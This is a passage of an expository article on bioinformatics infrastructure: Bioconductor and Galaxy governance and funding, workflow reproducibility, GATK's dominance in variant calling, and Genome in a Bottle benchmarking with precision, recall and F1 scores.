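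Requirements like these can also keep an old choice in place. BiocParallel, a package that splits a calculation across several processors, is in maintenance mode, which generally means that it gets fixes but no new features. At the board's July 2026 meeting, Henrik Bengtsson proposed either retiring it or rebuilding it on a newer framework. According to the minutes, the number of packages that depend on it keeps growing because Bioconductor's own submission guidelines recommend it. Using BiocParallel is also an item on the reviewers' checklist. Each new package that follows this advice makes an eventual switch harder. This lock-in is avoidable, and the proposed remedy was to delete the recommendation.

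Replacing a core class would be much harder. For example, packages throughout the collection depend on the current behavior of GRanges, a class that stores positions along the genome. In October 2025 the board considered setting up a group to update old infrastructure such as GRanges, after members had raised problems including its performance.

### Who decides and who pays

A small core team runs the build system, maintains the most important shared packages and coordinates releases, with guidance from two elected boards. The Technical Advisory Board handles infrastructure and package rules, and the Community Advisory Board focuses on areas such as training and outreach. The leaders of the project's main grants also sit on the technical board. The project's formal governance rules are still unsettled after more than 20 years. A draft charter was under discussion in May 2026, and in August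 the technical board debated changing its voting system or filling seats by invitation, but decided on neither.

Bioconductor doesn't pay most contributors for their packages, but its core team depends on a few grants. The main one comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It paid $1,335,931 in 2021, according to NIH's *Bioconductor* (2021), and $1,095,152 in 2024, a fall of 18% before inflation. The National Cancer Institute, also part of NIH, funds work on cancer genomics through a grant it renewed in 2024 for $5.2 million. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, has paid for training instructors, for hardware and for staff who support developers. Bioconductor (2024) announced that the initiative had funded five more of its projects that July.

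Several of these supports weakened at about the same time. The main NIH grant was due to end on 28 February 2026, and the project had to apply for renewal by 25 September 2025. That autumn Alexandru Mahmoud, one of the five core engineers, left the United States because of immigration concerns. Mahmoud had built several public services that nobody else on the team knew as well, including the system for user accounts. Mahmoud's proposal, *Maintaining and documenting seven Bioconductor services after sudden relocation of core engineer*, requested $10,000 to maintain and document the services part-time for a year. It won funding in a random draw.

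By March 2026 the technical board was discussing "urgent concerns" about a funding gap. NIH let the project carry over money from earlier years, which kept it going "at reduced effort", according to Bioconductor's March minutes. In May the board learned that the renewal application had received the highest possible score, and expected this to secure five more years of core operations. The board also noted that the Chan Zuckerberg programme had ended. By August the renewal had reached the stage at which NIH asks for final paperwork, but the August minutes record no award. The board was also waiting for an October decision from a new fund similar to the Chan Zuckerberg programme.

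NIH's reviewers gave Bioconductor the highest possible rating, but the project still spent months short of money because one grant ended before the next was in place. Grants for new work can add to the strain if they create services that need maintenance after the money runs out. Bioconductor now asks anyone planning a proposal that would need its core team or infrastructure to discuss the long-term costs with it before applying.

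## Galaxy: shared analysis for people who do not program

Bioconductor is of little use to biologists who don't write R. Galaxy, which began in 2005, lets them analyse data in a web browser. They upload files, pick a tool from a menu and fill in a form, and the job runs on a server that someone else maintains. Accounts on the big public servers, such as those in the United States, Europe and Australia, are free. Institutions can install Galaxy on their own machines, as some hospitals do to keep control of patient data.

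*Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses* (Afgan, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major public servers have more than 650,000 registered users, but only about 20,000 are active in an average month. Users run about two million jobs a month and can choose from nearly 11,000 tools. Galaxy Project's *GCC2026 abstract book* (2026) lists a talk on a registry of more than 180 Galaxy installations. Galaxy Project (2026) reported in July that it had found more than 15,600 papers citing Galaxy's own publications.

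### One analysis and its record

Suppose the biologist has RNA-seq reads from six samples, three of treated cells and three of untreated cells. She uploads a spreadsheet that lists each sample's file locations and group. She then runs a separate tool for each step, from trimming and aligning the reads to finding the genes whose expression differs between the groups with DESeq2. She could also run all the steps at once with a ready-made pipeline, which Galaxy calls a workflow.

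Galaxy records each step of an analysis in a panel called the history, storing the tool and its version, the input files, every parameter value and the output. If a colleague asks a biologist which reference genome she used, she can check the alignment step. She can also share the whole history through a link, turn it into a workflow for other data, or export it to a public archive. *Moving translational mass spectrometry imaging towards transparent and reproducible data analyses* (2022), a bladder cancer study, published all seven of its histories, including the raw and intermediate files.

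This kind of record is called provenance, and authors are bad at writing it by hand. *Investigating reproducibility and tracking provenance* (Kanwal, Khan and colleagues, 2017) cites a check of 50 randomly chosen papers that used BWA, a popular alignment program. Only seven gave both the version and the settings. Galaxy would have stored both automatically, whereas MIAME relied on authors to remember and properly describe what they had done.

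A version number may still not be enough to repeat an analysis, because an update to other software that the program relies on can change the result or stop the program from running. Galaxy deals with this by using containers, which bundle a program with the exact versions of the other software it needs, so that it runs the same way on a different machine or several years later. Galaxy Project's *Galaxy and Reusability* explains that many of these containers come ready-made from BioContainers, a public collection. Containers also let users mix versions within one analysis. Tekman, Batut and colleagues (2020), *A single-cell RNA-sequencing training and analysis suite using the Galaxy framework*, gives the example of a user who keeps the quality checks from an old version of a program and runs a later step in a new one.

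A container can't preserve anything outside it. If a tool relies on data from an online database that later changes or closes, the old result may be impossible to regenerate.

### How a tool gets in

Most analysis programs take typed commands. To add one to Galaxy, someone writes a wrapper, a file that defines the form the user sees, the command to run and the outputs to collect. The Intergalactic Utilities Commission, the main group that maintains wrappers, keeps them in a public GitHub repository. After a community member approves a wrapper, it goes into the ToolShed, a catalogue from which administrators install tools on their servers.

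The person who writes the wrapper often didn't write the program. Bioconductor's *Bringing Bioconductor to Galaxy* (2025) describes a small team wrapping GSVA, a Bioconductor package, at a joint event. They used Google's AI model Gemini for the first version, posted it as a draft for comments, and got advice from GSVA's developer. At the same event, Gareth Price of Galaxy Australia proposed adding a field to each tool's file that names its maintainer. One reason was credit, because a developer sees only one download when an administrator downloads a package that hundreds of people then use through Galaxy.

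When a new version of a program comes out, an automated system updates and tests its wrapper, and a person approves the result. If the new version changes the program's logic or output, someone with the right expertise has to revise the wrapper. In *Ten Common Misconceptions About Galaxy (and Why They Are Wrong!)*, Bacon, Batut and colleagues (2025) count 277 contributors to this work and put the catalogue at over 10,000 tools. They are Galaxy advocates, but they admit that the shortage of people limits what the project can maintain.

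Every Galaxy tool links to a help forum where users can ask questions, but the forum is largely separate from the developers' discussions. Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, traced 16,426 explicit links among Galaxy's bug reports, code changes and forum threads. Only 294 connected the forum with GitHub. With so few links, it is hard to tell whether a problem that users keep reporting ever got fixed. This doesn't prove that developers miss bugs, since many forum questions don't need a code change.

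### Tutorials as a source of defaults

Like Bioconductor's package review, wrapper approval mostly checks that the software works. It doesn't settle which of the competing tools a beginner should use. For the first stage of single-cell analysis alone, Tekman and colleagues list several alternatives within Galaxy.

Much of the guidance comes from the Galaxy Training Network, a volunteer effort with over 500 free tutorials. A typical tutorial supplies practice data, explains which tools to run, in what order and with what settings, and asks questions with hidden answers so learners can test themselves. The network also runs a free online course each year, which had more than 3,500 registrations in 2025. The Galaxy Project put the 2026 attendance at over 2,000.

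This probably gives tutorial authors a lot of influence. A learner who copies a setting from the practice data to her own data adopts it as her default, whether or not the author meant it as a recommendation. Bacon and colleagues mention trainers' reports that some participants learned an analysis during the day and ran it on their own data that evening. These anecdotes are good evidence that the training spreads practices quickly, but neither they nor the attendance figures can show whether the resulting analyses are any better.

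In 2026, Galaxy added another source of advice, an AI assistant called ChatGXY that can suggest tools and tutorials and help with errors. Participants in a discussion of AI at that year's conference wanted such help to be optional and a clear record of what the AI had contributed.

### Whether the record makes results reproducible

The Galaxy Project claims that users can always reproduce old analyses exactly because Galaxy keeps every version of every tool. In the best available test, *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023), Alam, Roy and Serebrenik tried to use each of 307 workflows randomly sampled from those that Galaxy users had shared publicly. The results were less favorable than this claim suggests.

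Of 307 shared Galaxy workflows, 130 (42%) worked without changes, another 95 worked after mostly minor edits, and 82 did not work at all. The most common problem was a tool that needed updating, which affected 39% of the workflows. About 12% contained tools that Galaxy had removed from its repository, which appears to conflict with the promise to keep everything. In 10%, the tools were not connected to one another, which was the fault of whoever had shared the workflow.

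These numbers may underestimate the problem. Before sampling, the team discarded workflows without a proper name or description, and the people doing the repairs had more than five years' experience. The team also tested whether a workflow could be used, not whether it gave the original result. Replacing an old tool with a new version may get a workflow running again but change its output.

Analyses written in ordinary code also seem to do very badly when rerun. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* (Babb, Bult and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of over 27,000 notebooks (documents that mix code with text) linked to biomedical papers. Only 3% gave identical results when rerun automatically. This figure is not comparable to Galaxy's 42%, because the notebooks had to reproduce their results exactly and had no expert to help them along. A fair comparison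 would rerun similar published analyses, some done in Galaxy and some in code, and check the results of both against the originals.

Galaxy clearly makes it easier to find out what someone did, but the evidence that it also makes the result easier to reproduce is weaker. *From Peer-Reviewed to Peer-Reproduced in Scholarly Publishing* (2015) used Galaxy workflows to redo the analysis in a paper on genome assembly, and got results consistent with the published ones. But Kanwal and colleagues built the same variant-finding pipeline in Galaxy and two other systems, and found that all three left some requirements undocumented, which caused runs to fail.

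Even a perfect rerun would not show that the method was right. If the biologist's treatment shuts down most of the genes in her cells, DESeq2's normalisation may give her a wrong list, and anyone who reruns her history in Galaxy will get the same one. Tekman and colleagues warn that in single-cell work, early steps such as filtering can lead to "wildly different results on the same data". The history shows which filter she chose but not whether it was a sensible one. Goecks, Nekrutenko and Taylor (2010), in *Galaxy*, acknowledged part of this problem. Galaxy automatically records what the user did, and they provided annotations so that she could explain why, but she has to write these herself.

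### Reviewing whole pipelines: nf-core

The nf-core community, by contrast, collects complete pipelines written in Nextflow, a language for describing multi-step analyses, and aims to have only one for each kind of task. Someone who arrives with a second RNA-seq pipeline is supposed to help improve the existing one instead. Community members review each pipeline as a whole before its first release.

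A review of the whole pipeline can catch mistakes in how tools are combined. For example, a Galaxy user might align her reads to one version of the human genome and then count them using gene positions from another. Both tools would work as intended, but many of the counts would be wrong. A pipeline that sets up both steps together can prevent this. Having one pipeline per task also makes results from different laboratories easier to compare and saves volunteers from maintaining several versions of the same pipeline.

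nf-core gives researchers less freedom than Galaxy and has a narrower audience. People usually run its pipelines by typing commands, on computers they have to find for themselves, which rules out many of the biologists Galaxy was built for. The standard pipeline may not suit an unusual experiment, whereas a researcher using Galaxy could assemble her own. A poor default in the only pipeline for a task will also affect nearly everyone who does that task. Researchers who use the same pipeline can still choose different settings, and the five that Wessels Perelo and colleagues compared all belonged to nf-core's RNA-seq pipeline.

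Whole-pipeline review does not eliminate maintenance either. Earlier research summarised by Alam and colleagues (2026) found that nf-core contributors were busy with testing, bug fixes, containers and version updates, much as Galaxy's contributors are.

Galaxy has borrowed some of this model. Its Intergalactic Workflow Commission publishes peer-reviewed workflows, and an automated system retests them whenever one of their tools changes. These workflows are probably the better starting point for a beginner, but the commission has only 50 contributors, compared with 277 for the tool wrappers, and using its workflows is optional.

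### Who pays for the computers

Each extra user of Galaxy's servers needs processors and disk space that somebody has to pay for. The European server alone has more than 9,000 processor cores and 5 petabytes of storage. An extra Bioconductor user costs that project very little, because most users run its packages on their own machines. Any service that offers free remote access to the internals of large AI models has the same problem as Galaxy.

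In the United States, Galaxy's core developers depend heavily on federal grants. Their main grant comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which also funds Bioconductor. NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources U24 Program* (2025) shows that this grant fell by 20%, from $1,863,874 in 2023 to $1,495,733 in 2024. NIH's *Democratization of Data Analysis in Life Sciences Through Galaxy* (2021) lists the project period as ending on 31 January 2026, so any later funding depended on a renewal. Galaxy has other grants, but they may not reduce the risk much. One of Bacon's co-authors lists six awards, five from NIH and one from the National Science Foundation.

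NHGRI's 2025 plan would also change what it funds, covering the operation and maintenance of established resources but not the development of new tools. This would suit a mature platform like Galaxy because ordinary research grants tend to neglect maintenance, but Galaxy would have to find money for new tools elsewhere. Competition could be strong. NIH's forecast *Genomic Community Resources (U24 Clinical Trials Not Allowed)*, last updated in May 2026, listed six expected awards worth $30 million in total, with projects starting in December 2027, whereas NHGRI supported more than 40 resources in 2024. However, NHGRI planned further funding rounds and has other programmes.

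Galaxy often runs analyses on computers that belong to other organisations. The main US server runs many of its larger jobs on Jetstream2, an academic cloud. When Jetstream2 scheduled two days of maintenance in August 2026, Galaxy Project's *Scheduled Cluster Maintenance August 4-5 2026* (2026) warned that many large jobs and most interactive tools would be unavailable. Users could still log in, reach their data and start smaller analyses.

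Europe relies more on national and institutional hosting, supplemented by European Union projects. One of these, EuroScienceGateway, finished in August 2025. While it ran, registrations on the European server rose from about 30,000 to over 130,000, monthly active users doubled to more than 6,000, and the project added over 800 tools. The users and tools remain, but the project's funding has ended. A successor is coordinated from Freiburg, where the European server is based. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it has EU funding to reduce the energy and storage that Galaxy jobs use. That should lower the cost of each job, but the grant is not a general operating budget.

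Jain (2025), in *Galaxy Sustainability Report*, calls Galaxy a "low-risk, high-reward investment". Bacon and colleagues present this as an external evaluation, but the report came from EuroScienceGateway, which was itself building up Galaxy. The low-risk verdict is plausible for Galaxy as a whole, since no single funder pays for all the servers and anyone may run the software. The verdict is less reassuring for a laboratory that depends on one free server. If that server closed, the laboratory could export its histories and import them into another server, provided one had room for its data and jobs.

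## Finding DNA variants: a dominant pipeline and a public benchmark

Bioconductor and Galaxy offer many competing methods and mostly leave the choice to the user. Researchers looking for DNA variants have had more guidance. One institute's pipeline became the usual choice, and a separate consortium built a public test with known answers that anyone can use to check how well the pipeline performs.

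A variant caller is a program that estimates, at each position in the genome, whether reads that differ from the reference reflect a real difference or an error. People have two copies of most chromosomes, so a true variant usually appears in about half of the reads or in nearly all of them. Errors usually appear in only a few, so a difference is hard to classify when the share of reads showing it falls between these levels.

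Many early callers handled these cases with Bayes' theorem. If $g$ is a genotype (the pair of letters a person has at a position) and $R$ is the set of reads that cover it, then

$$P(g \mid R) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{i} P(r_i \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{i} P(r_i \mid g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is how common the genotype is in general, and $P(r_i \mid g)$ is the probability of read $i$ if the person has that genotype.

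Suppose 20 reads cover a position where the reference has an A. Fourteen show A, six show G, and each letter has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the person has two As, all six Gs are errors, which has a probability of about 0.99¹⁴ × 0.01⁶, or 8.7 × 10⁻¹³. If the person has one A and one G, each read has an even chance of showing either letter, and the probability is 0.5²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. That is about 1.1 million times higher. Positions with two different letters are rare, however. If they make up one position in 1,000, the odds fall to about 1,100 to 1, which still makes a variant 99.9% probable. (This version counts every error as a G and leaves out the negligible chance of two Gs.)

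Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the reads are independent. Laboratories often copy DNA before sequencing it, so two reads may come from the same original molecule and share an error. If two of the six G reads were duplicates, removing them would leave 18 reads, four of them with a G, and the probability of a variant would fall from 99.9% to about 30%.

Duplicate reads are common. According to Blazyte, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Fifteen Years of the Genome Analysis Toolkit as the De Facto Standard*, they made up about 20% of the aligned reads in the pilot of the 1000 Genomes Project, an early survey of human variation. The error rates reported by sequencing machines can also be wrong. In one early dataset, only 1.6% to 5.3% of the letters given a 10% chance of error were wrong. Reads that span a small insertion or deletion (an indel) are easy to misalign, which can create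 a cluster of false single-letter differences.

### How GATK became the usual pipeline

The Broad Institute, which Harvard and MIT govern jointly, released the Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK) in 2010 with corrections for several of these errors. Its statistics resembled those of earlier variant callers, and Blazyte and colleagues attribute much of its success to engineering. GATK could divide a genome into pieces, process them in parallel and combine the results, which made it practical for very large datasets.

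GATK also fit easily into existing workflows. It reads alignments in SAM format or its binary version, BAM, which most alignment programs already produced, and writes variants to VCF files. A laboratory could therefore adopt GATK without replacing its aligner or sequencing machine.

Large projects gave GATK credibility early on. The 1000 Genomes Project and The Cancer Genome Atlas were using it before its first paper came out. Blazyte and colleagues list 29 genome projects with at least 1,000 participants, though the list is not a random sample. Eighteen used GATK in their main work, one used it only for comparison, and five had not disclosed whether they used it. Four relied on genotyping arrays, which test for variants chosen in advance and do not need this kind of software. Only one, the American project TOPMed, used a different sequencing pipeline.

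In late 2013 and 2014, the GATK team turned its advice into the "Best Practices", a documented pipeline with recommended settings and the reference files to go with them. In outline, the current version for inherited variants has five steps:

1. **Mark duplicate reads**, so that the caller does not count them as separate evidence.
2. **Recalibrate the error rates** that the machine reported, by counting mismatches at positions where people are not known to differ.
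3. **Run HaplotypeCaller**, GATK's main caller, which reconstructs the likely sequences around a suspicious position and compares each read with them.
4. **Combine people.** HaplotypeCaller saves a gVCF file for each person, which also records how strong the evidence is where it found no variant. Adding one person to a study then doesn't require going back to everyone else's reads.
5. **Filter the list** with a statistical model trained on variants that researchers already trust.

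The GATK team, not an outside committee, wrote this standard, drawing on its experience with the large projects. It spread because laboratories could use it instead of designing their own pipelines. The Broad also published the steps as tested, ready-to-run code, and nf-core offers its own reviewed version.

GATK's licence changed several times. The software was fully open source until its second major version, when the Broad began charging companies but kept it free for academic and nonprofit research. By then GATK reportedly had about 100,000 users a month, and research grants did not reliably pay for maintenance or support. The fourth version, released in 2018, was free for everyone again. This change coincided with partnerships with companies such as Illumina, Intel and Microsoft, but the Broad has not made public how much these contributed. GATK kept its leading position throughout,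 so the restrictive licence for companies evidently did not drive away enough users to threaten that position.

Blazyte and colleagues argue that without GATK, laboratories would probably have built incompatible pipelines, and that sharing it has saved millions of dollars. This is plausible, but they don't calculate the savings, and they openly admire the software. The common pipeline also fits some users badly. Its default settings suit human DNA read in short pieces. The filtering model needs large lists of trusted variants, which many other species lack, and analyzing plants with more than two copies of each chromosome requires careful adjustment or another tool.

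### Testing for lock-in

GATK may have dominated for fifteen years because it was locked in, or simply because it was good. One test is whether steps stay in the pipeline after they stop being useful.

Early versions of the Best Practices included a separate step to realign reads around indels. The GATK team removed it because HaplotypeCaller does its own realignment, which made the step redundant. The Best Practices still include recalibration of error rates, but it is less clear whether this step is needed. In *Bioinformatics of germline variant discovery for rare disease diagnostics*, Barbitoff, Ushakov and colleagues (2024) describe the effects of both realignment and recalibration as subtle and consider them optional with callers from outside GATK.

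Old steps may last longer in hospitals. One clinical pipeline from 2014 included the separate realignment step, and its developers validated all the steps together as a unit. European recommendations advise laboratories to re-evaluate a clinical pipeline when they adopt new versions of its tools. This protects patients but makes every improvement more work. Neither review reports how many laboratories still run unnecessary steps, so the evidence that laboratories keep them out of habit is fairly weak.

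The evidence for lock-in is much better for the reference genome. In early 2024, Barbitoff and colleagues reported that most clinical sequencing laboratories still used GRCh37, although its successor, GRCh38, had been available for about ten years. GRCh38 is better for finding variants, but clinical laboratories also need to know how common each variant is, and the main databases of variant frequencies used GRCh37 positions. The 1000 Genomes Project did not offer a version realigned to GRCh38 until 2017. Another major database, gnomAD, at first converted its old positions to GRCh38, which gives slightly different results from reanalysing the reads.

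Staying on GRCh37 leaves more protein-coding DNA in stretches where short reads often fit more than one place. The median was about 662,000 letters with GRCh37, compared with about 430,000 with T2T-CHM13, the complete reference from 2022. Barbitoff and colleagues expect the move to T2T-CHM13 to take even longer than the move to GRCh38.

Variant callers have been easier to replace. In tests by Barbitoff and colleagues, DeepVariant, a Google program that uses a neural network, gave the best results on every dataset and type of variant. They still described HaplotypeCaller as the most widely used caller. Some users had a good reason to stay with it, because only GATK could combine data from large groups of people without extra software. A separate program, GLnexus, can now do this for DeepVariant, using the same gVCF file format as GATK. The Broad has also worked with Illumina to make GATK compatible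 with DRAGEN, Illumina's faster commercial system.

The difference probably comes from how much else a laboratory has to change. With common file formats, it can swap one caller for another and keep its aligner, databases and reports. But a new reference changes the positions of variants throughout the genome, so the laboratory has to convert or redo old results and databases. Interpretability may have a similar problem with GPT-2 small, since circuits and feature labels worked out for it may not carry over to a better model.

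### Genome in a Bottle

To show that a newer caller is better, researchers need samples with known variants. The main source of these samples is Genome in a Bottle (GIAB), a consortium based at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has studied the genomes of seven people in detail: a woman from Utah, known as HG001 or NA12878, and two families of mother, father and son, one of Ashkenazi Jewish and one of Han Chinese ancestry. NIST sells DNA from five of them, each extracted from a single large batch of cells, so that different laboratories can sequence nearly identical material. The Ashkenazi son, HG002, has become the most important of the seven.

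GIAB publishes two files for each person. One is a truth set, a list of variants that users treat as correct. The other marks the benchmark regions, where GIAB considers the list complete. Users score a variant caller only within these regions, where any variant it reports that is not on the list counts as a mistake.

*Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) explains how GIAB built version 4.2.1 of its benchmark, which is still widely used. The team sequenced the same people with several technologies and ran several callers on the results. Different technologies make different mistakes. Short reads from Illumina machines have few errors but often fit several places in the genome, while long reads from Pacific Biosciences (PacBio) machines can reach past a repeated stretch into unique DNA on either side. The team used expert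 rules to decide which methods to trust at each position. Where methods disagreed and the team had no evidence that one of them was biased, it left the position out.

It also excluded whole types of region. The largest is the centromeres and similar repetitive DNA, at about 58 million letters of GRCh38. About 40 million more lie in and around large insertions, deletions and rearrangements. Another 29 million or so were removed because HG002 may have an extra copy of a sequence that appears only once in the reference. If the copies differ by a letter, a caller can't easily assign the variant to one of them, and there is no agreed way to record it.

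These exclusions make the remaining answers more reliable, but they leave out the places where callers are most likely to fail. Barbitoff and colleagues compared callers inside and outside the regions that all seven people have in common. The share of variants that only one caller reported, or only one missed, was up to 100 times higher outside those regions, where nearly 13% of known disease-causing variants lie.

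A more awkward problem is that version 4.2.1 of the truth set was built partly from GATK's own calls, along with those of DeepVariant and other programs. If these programs share an error, the truth set may repeat it, and a caller that gets the position right would then be scored as wrong.

GIAB checks for this by testing whether the truth set reliably identifies errors. Before the final release, developers of 13 sets of variant calls each examined a random sample of the places where their calls disagreed with a draft. GIAB required the draft to be right in at least half of these cases. It was right in 96% of them in the regions covered by the previous version and 91% in the newly added ones. The team also tested 1,516 variants in difficult genes with Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one short piece at a time, and only five appeared to conflict with the results. Outside checks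 like this are possible because HG002 has a definite DNA sequence that a different instrument can read.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure of a variant caller's performance. A genome has about three billion positions and only a few million variants, so a program that reported no variants would be correct at about 99.9% of positions. The usual scores therefore leave out positions where a caller correctly reports nothing. They are based on true positives (TP), the real variants the caller found; false positives (FP), the variants it reported that aren't real; and false negatives (FN), the real variants it missed.

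$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported variants that are real, and recall is the share of real variants that the caller found. F1 is high only if both are high. Counting is hard because two programs can describe the same change differently. For example, one may report a single replacement of several letters where another reports two small deletions. Specialised comparison software reconstructs the sequence that each description implies, so that differences in notation don't lower a caller's score.

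The following made-up caller shows how much the score depends on the regions:

| Regions | Real variants | Found | Missed | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3,000,000 | 2,994,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.9985 |
| Hard | 300,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
| Both | 3,300,000 | 3,234,000 | 66,000 | 33,000 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

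The caller looks nearly perfect on the easy regions, with an F1 of 0.9985. Adding the hard regions increases the number of real variants by only 10%, but the number of mistakes rises from 9,000 to 99,000. F1 falls only to 0.985, so the error rate, 1 − F1, is more informative here. It rises tenfold, from 0.0015 to 0.015. The caller misses one in five variants in the hard regions, which isn't apparent from the combined score.

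Real callers behave much the same way. Wagner and colleagues scored a standard GATK analysis of HG002 against two versions of the truth set. The analysis missed 1,960 single-letter variants (SNVs) on the older version and 16,615 on version 4.2.1, which covers more of the difficult DNA. Nearly all the missed variants were in duplicated stretches or other places where short reads are hard to align.

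A truth set that is too easy can even rank methods in the wrong order. Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Small variant benchmark from a complete assembly of X and Y chromosomes*, scored two sets of DeepVariant calls from PacBio reads, one from 2020 and one from 2023. For indels, the newer calls had a lower F1 on version 4.2.1 (0.982 against 0.996) but a clearly higher one on the harder X and Y benchmark (0.856 against 0.741). Both results can be right, because the newer reads were longer but had more errors in runs of a single repeated letter. Users need to know which kind of region matters for their work, and a single score doesn't show that.

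### The precisionFDA challenges

If the answers are public, developers can adjust their programs to match them. The usual protection is blinding, or hiding the answers until everyone has submitted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps a private test set for the same reason. GIAB and precisionFDA, an online platform the FDA started in 2015, have run two blinded contests.

In the 2016 contest, participants looked for variants in short reads from two genomes, HG001 and HG002. Only the correct variants for HG001 were public. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*, call this the first blinded contest for inherited variants. The results showed no clear sign that developers had tuned their methods to HG001, but the contest tested only the relatively easy regions that the truth set then covered.

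The 2020 contest was harder and used three kinds of data: Illumina short reads, PacBio long reads, and longer but more error-prone reads from Oxford Nanopore. Twenty teams submitted 64 sets of calls. They could practise on HG002, whose truth set was now public, and the organisers scored them on HG002's parents. The test was only partly blind, because HG002 inherited half of each parent's DNA and so already revealed many of their variants. Older truth sets for the easy regions of the parents' genomes were also public. The organisers would have preferred unrelated people, but preparing suitable truth sets would have delayed the contest by a year or more.

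The winning F1 scores below are averaged over the two parents. The MHC is a group of immune-system genes that vary greatly from person to person.

| Data | All benchmark regions | Hard-to-align regions | MHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.992 |
| PacBio | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Oxford Nanopore | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Combined technologies | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.998 |

Three teams tied for first place overall with combined data. Most entries used deep learning, but the best short-read entries did not. They did better because they aligned reads to a graph, a reference that includes common alternative sequences as well as the standard one. Reporting the regions separately revealed strengths that a single ranking would have hidden. For example, the best short-read entry in the MHC, from the company Seven Bridges, ranked sixth among short-read entries overall.

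Which regions are hard depends on the sequencing technology. Oxford Nanopore did better in the hard-to-align regions than overall, partly because the truth set for those regions left out long runs of a single DNA letter, which Nanopore handles poorly.

The organisers also scored the 2016 winners' original calls against the newer truth set, and the SNV error rates were up to ten times higher than in the 2016 contest. The 2016 scores were accurate for the regions they covered, but would have badly misled anyone who took them as scores for the whole genome. The field had also progressed, as several short-read entries from 2020 beat the 2016 winners on the newer truth set despite having less data.

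The contests were weaker as a source of reusable methods. The organisers did not require working code because they wanted to include experimental methods, and many entries were hard to reproduce. Five of the 20 teams did not contribute method descriptions to the paper, and it omits their results. Because each team chose its own combination of tools, the contest also couldn't show which part of a pipeline improved its performance.

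### A complete genome as the answer key

GIAB has covered more of the genome with each version. *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing* (Li, Keskus and colleagues, 2025) puts its initial coverage, in 2014, at about 77% of the letters in GRCh37's non-sex chromosomes. Version 4.2.1 covered 94% of the same reference. The paper describes a "virtuous cycle" in which benchmarks help developers improve their methods, and better methods make harder benchmarks possible.

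But these percentages are measured against an incomplete reference. In *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of variants with HG002's own genome, reconstructing the maternal and paternal chromosomes from end to end. They detected no errors in 99.4% of it. Most of the remainder is in long arrays of nearly identical genes that are still too repetitive to read reliably. Excluding these arrays, the new benchmark covers 99.9% of HG002's genome, compared with 85.2% for version 4.2.1.

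The top callers had reached F1 scores of nearly 0.999 on the older benchmarks, which suggested that little was left to improve. To see what those benchmarks had missed, Hansen and colleagues checked an earlier reconstruction of HG002's genome and found 66,544 errors. Only 30,505 of them were in places that could be tested even with an updated list of variants.

They also rebuilt HG002's genome from variant calls, by changing the letters in a reference that a leading pipeline had marked as different. With GRCh38 as the reference, the result covered about 93% of the real genome and had roughly one error in every 5,000 to 10,000 letters. The best existing reconstruction made directly from long reads covered 99.94%, with about one error in every 126,000 letters. Calling variants against a reference may therefore be the wrong long-term goal, even with a very good caller.

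The team made 38,037 small corrections to the first version of the answer key, which took a lot of human judgement. Volunteers on GitHub checked random examples from many of the proposed groups of corrections, and the team applied a group only if it judged most of the examples to be right. The answer key is still not perfect. Cells change slightly as laboratories grow them, so a new batch may not match the published sequence exactly. In some repetitive regions, only one technology can produce readable data, so there is no independent data to check it against.

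Laboratories will need time to switch. Doctors still work with lists of variants, and there are no standard scores yet for comparing whole genomes. GIAB is making new truth sets from the complete sequence, but NIST describes them as drafts under evaluation, and researchers still use the older version 4.2.1. In 2026, *Scalable and comprehensive mosaic variant calling using DRAGEN* reported scores on both the old version and a new draft, while *Ensilication preserves high-molecular weight native DNA for clinical long-read sequencing* used version 4.2.1 for its genome-wide scores. Using the old version keeps results comparable with earlier papers, so researchers can become locked into benchmarks too.

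### The same few genomes

The complete genome solves the problem of missing regions for one person, HG002, but the field still depends on that person's genome. Developers use it to train neural networks, choose settings and calculate the scores they report. Its entire sequence is now public, so nobody can use it for a blind test again.

Olson and colleagues checked for over-fitting, in which a method works better on the data its developers used than on new data. They divided each entry's error rate on the parents by its error rate on HG002, so a ratio well above 1 would be a sign of over-fitting. The median was 1.06 for short reads, but ratios were generally higher for machine-learning methods that used PacBio or combined data, including the best performers. Differences between the three family members' data could also have affected the ratios. For Oxford Nanopore the ratio was below 1, probably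 because the parents' DNA had been sequenced much more deeply.

Barbitoff and colleagues compared callers on GIAB samples and on unrelated people of diverse ancestries, and found no sign of over-fitting. This is compatible with the warning signs, which were mainly in newer long-read methods, because the comparison covered mostly mature short-read ones. Over-fitting seems to have been modest so far, but HG002's parents are a weak test of it because they share so much of HG002's DNA. The seven GIAB genomes also represent only European, Ashkenazi Jewish and Han Chinese ancestry, so they can't be used to test how well a method works for other groups, such as people of African ancestry, who tend to have more variants.

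### Authors who test their own methods

Developers are the first to test most new methods. Mallona, Soneson and colleagues (2025), in *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics*, point out that such comparisons are hardly neutral, because their purpose is usually to show that the new method is good. Even honest developers may bias the comparison by spending weeks adjusting their own program while running its rivals on default settings. If they simulate the test data, they may unknowingly build in the same assumptions as their method.

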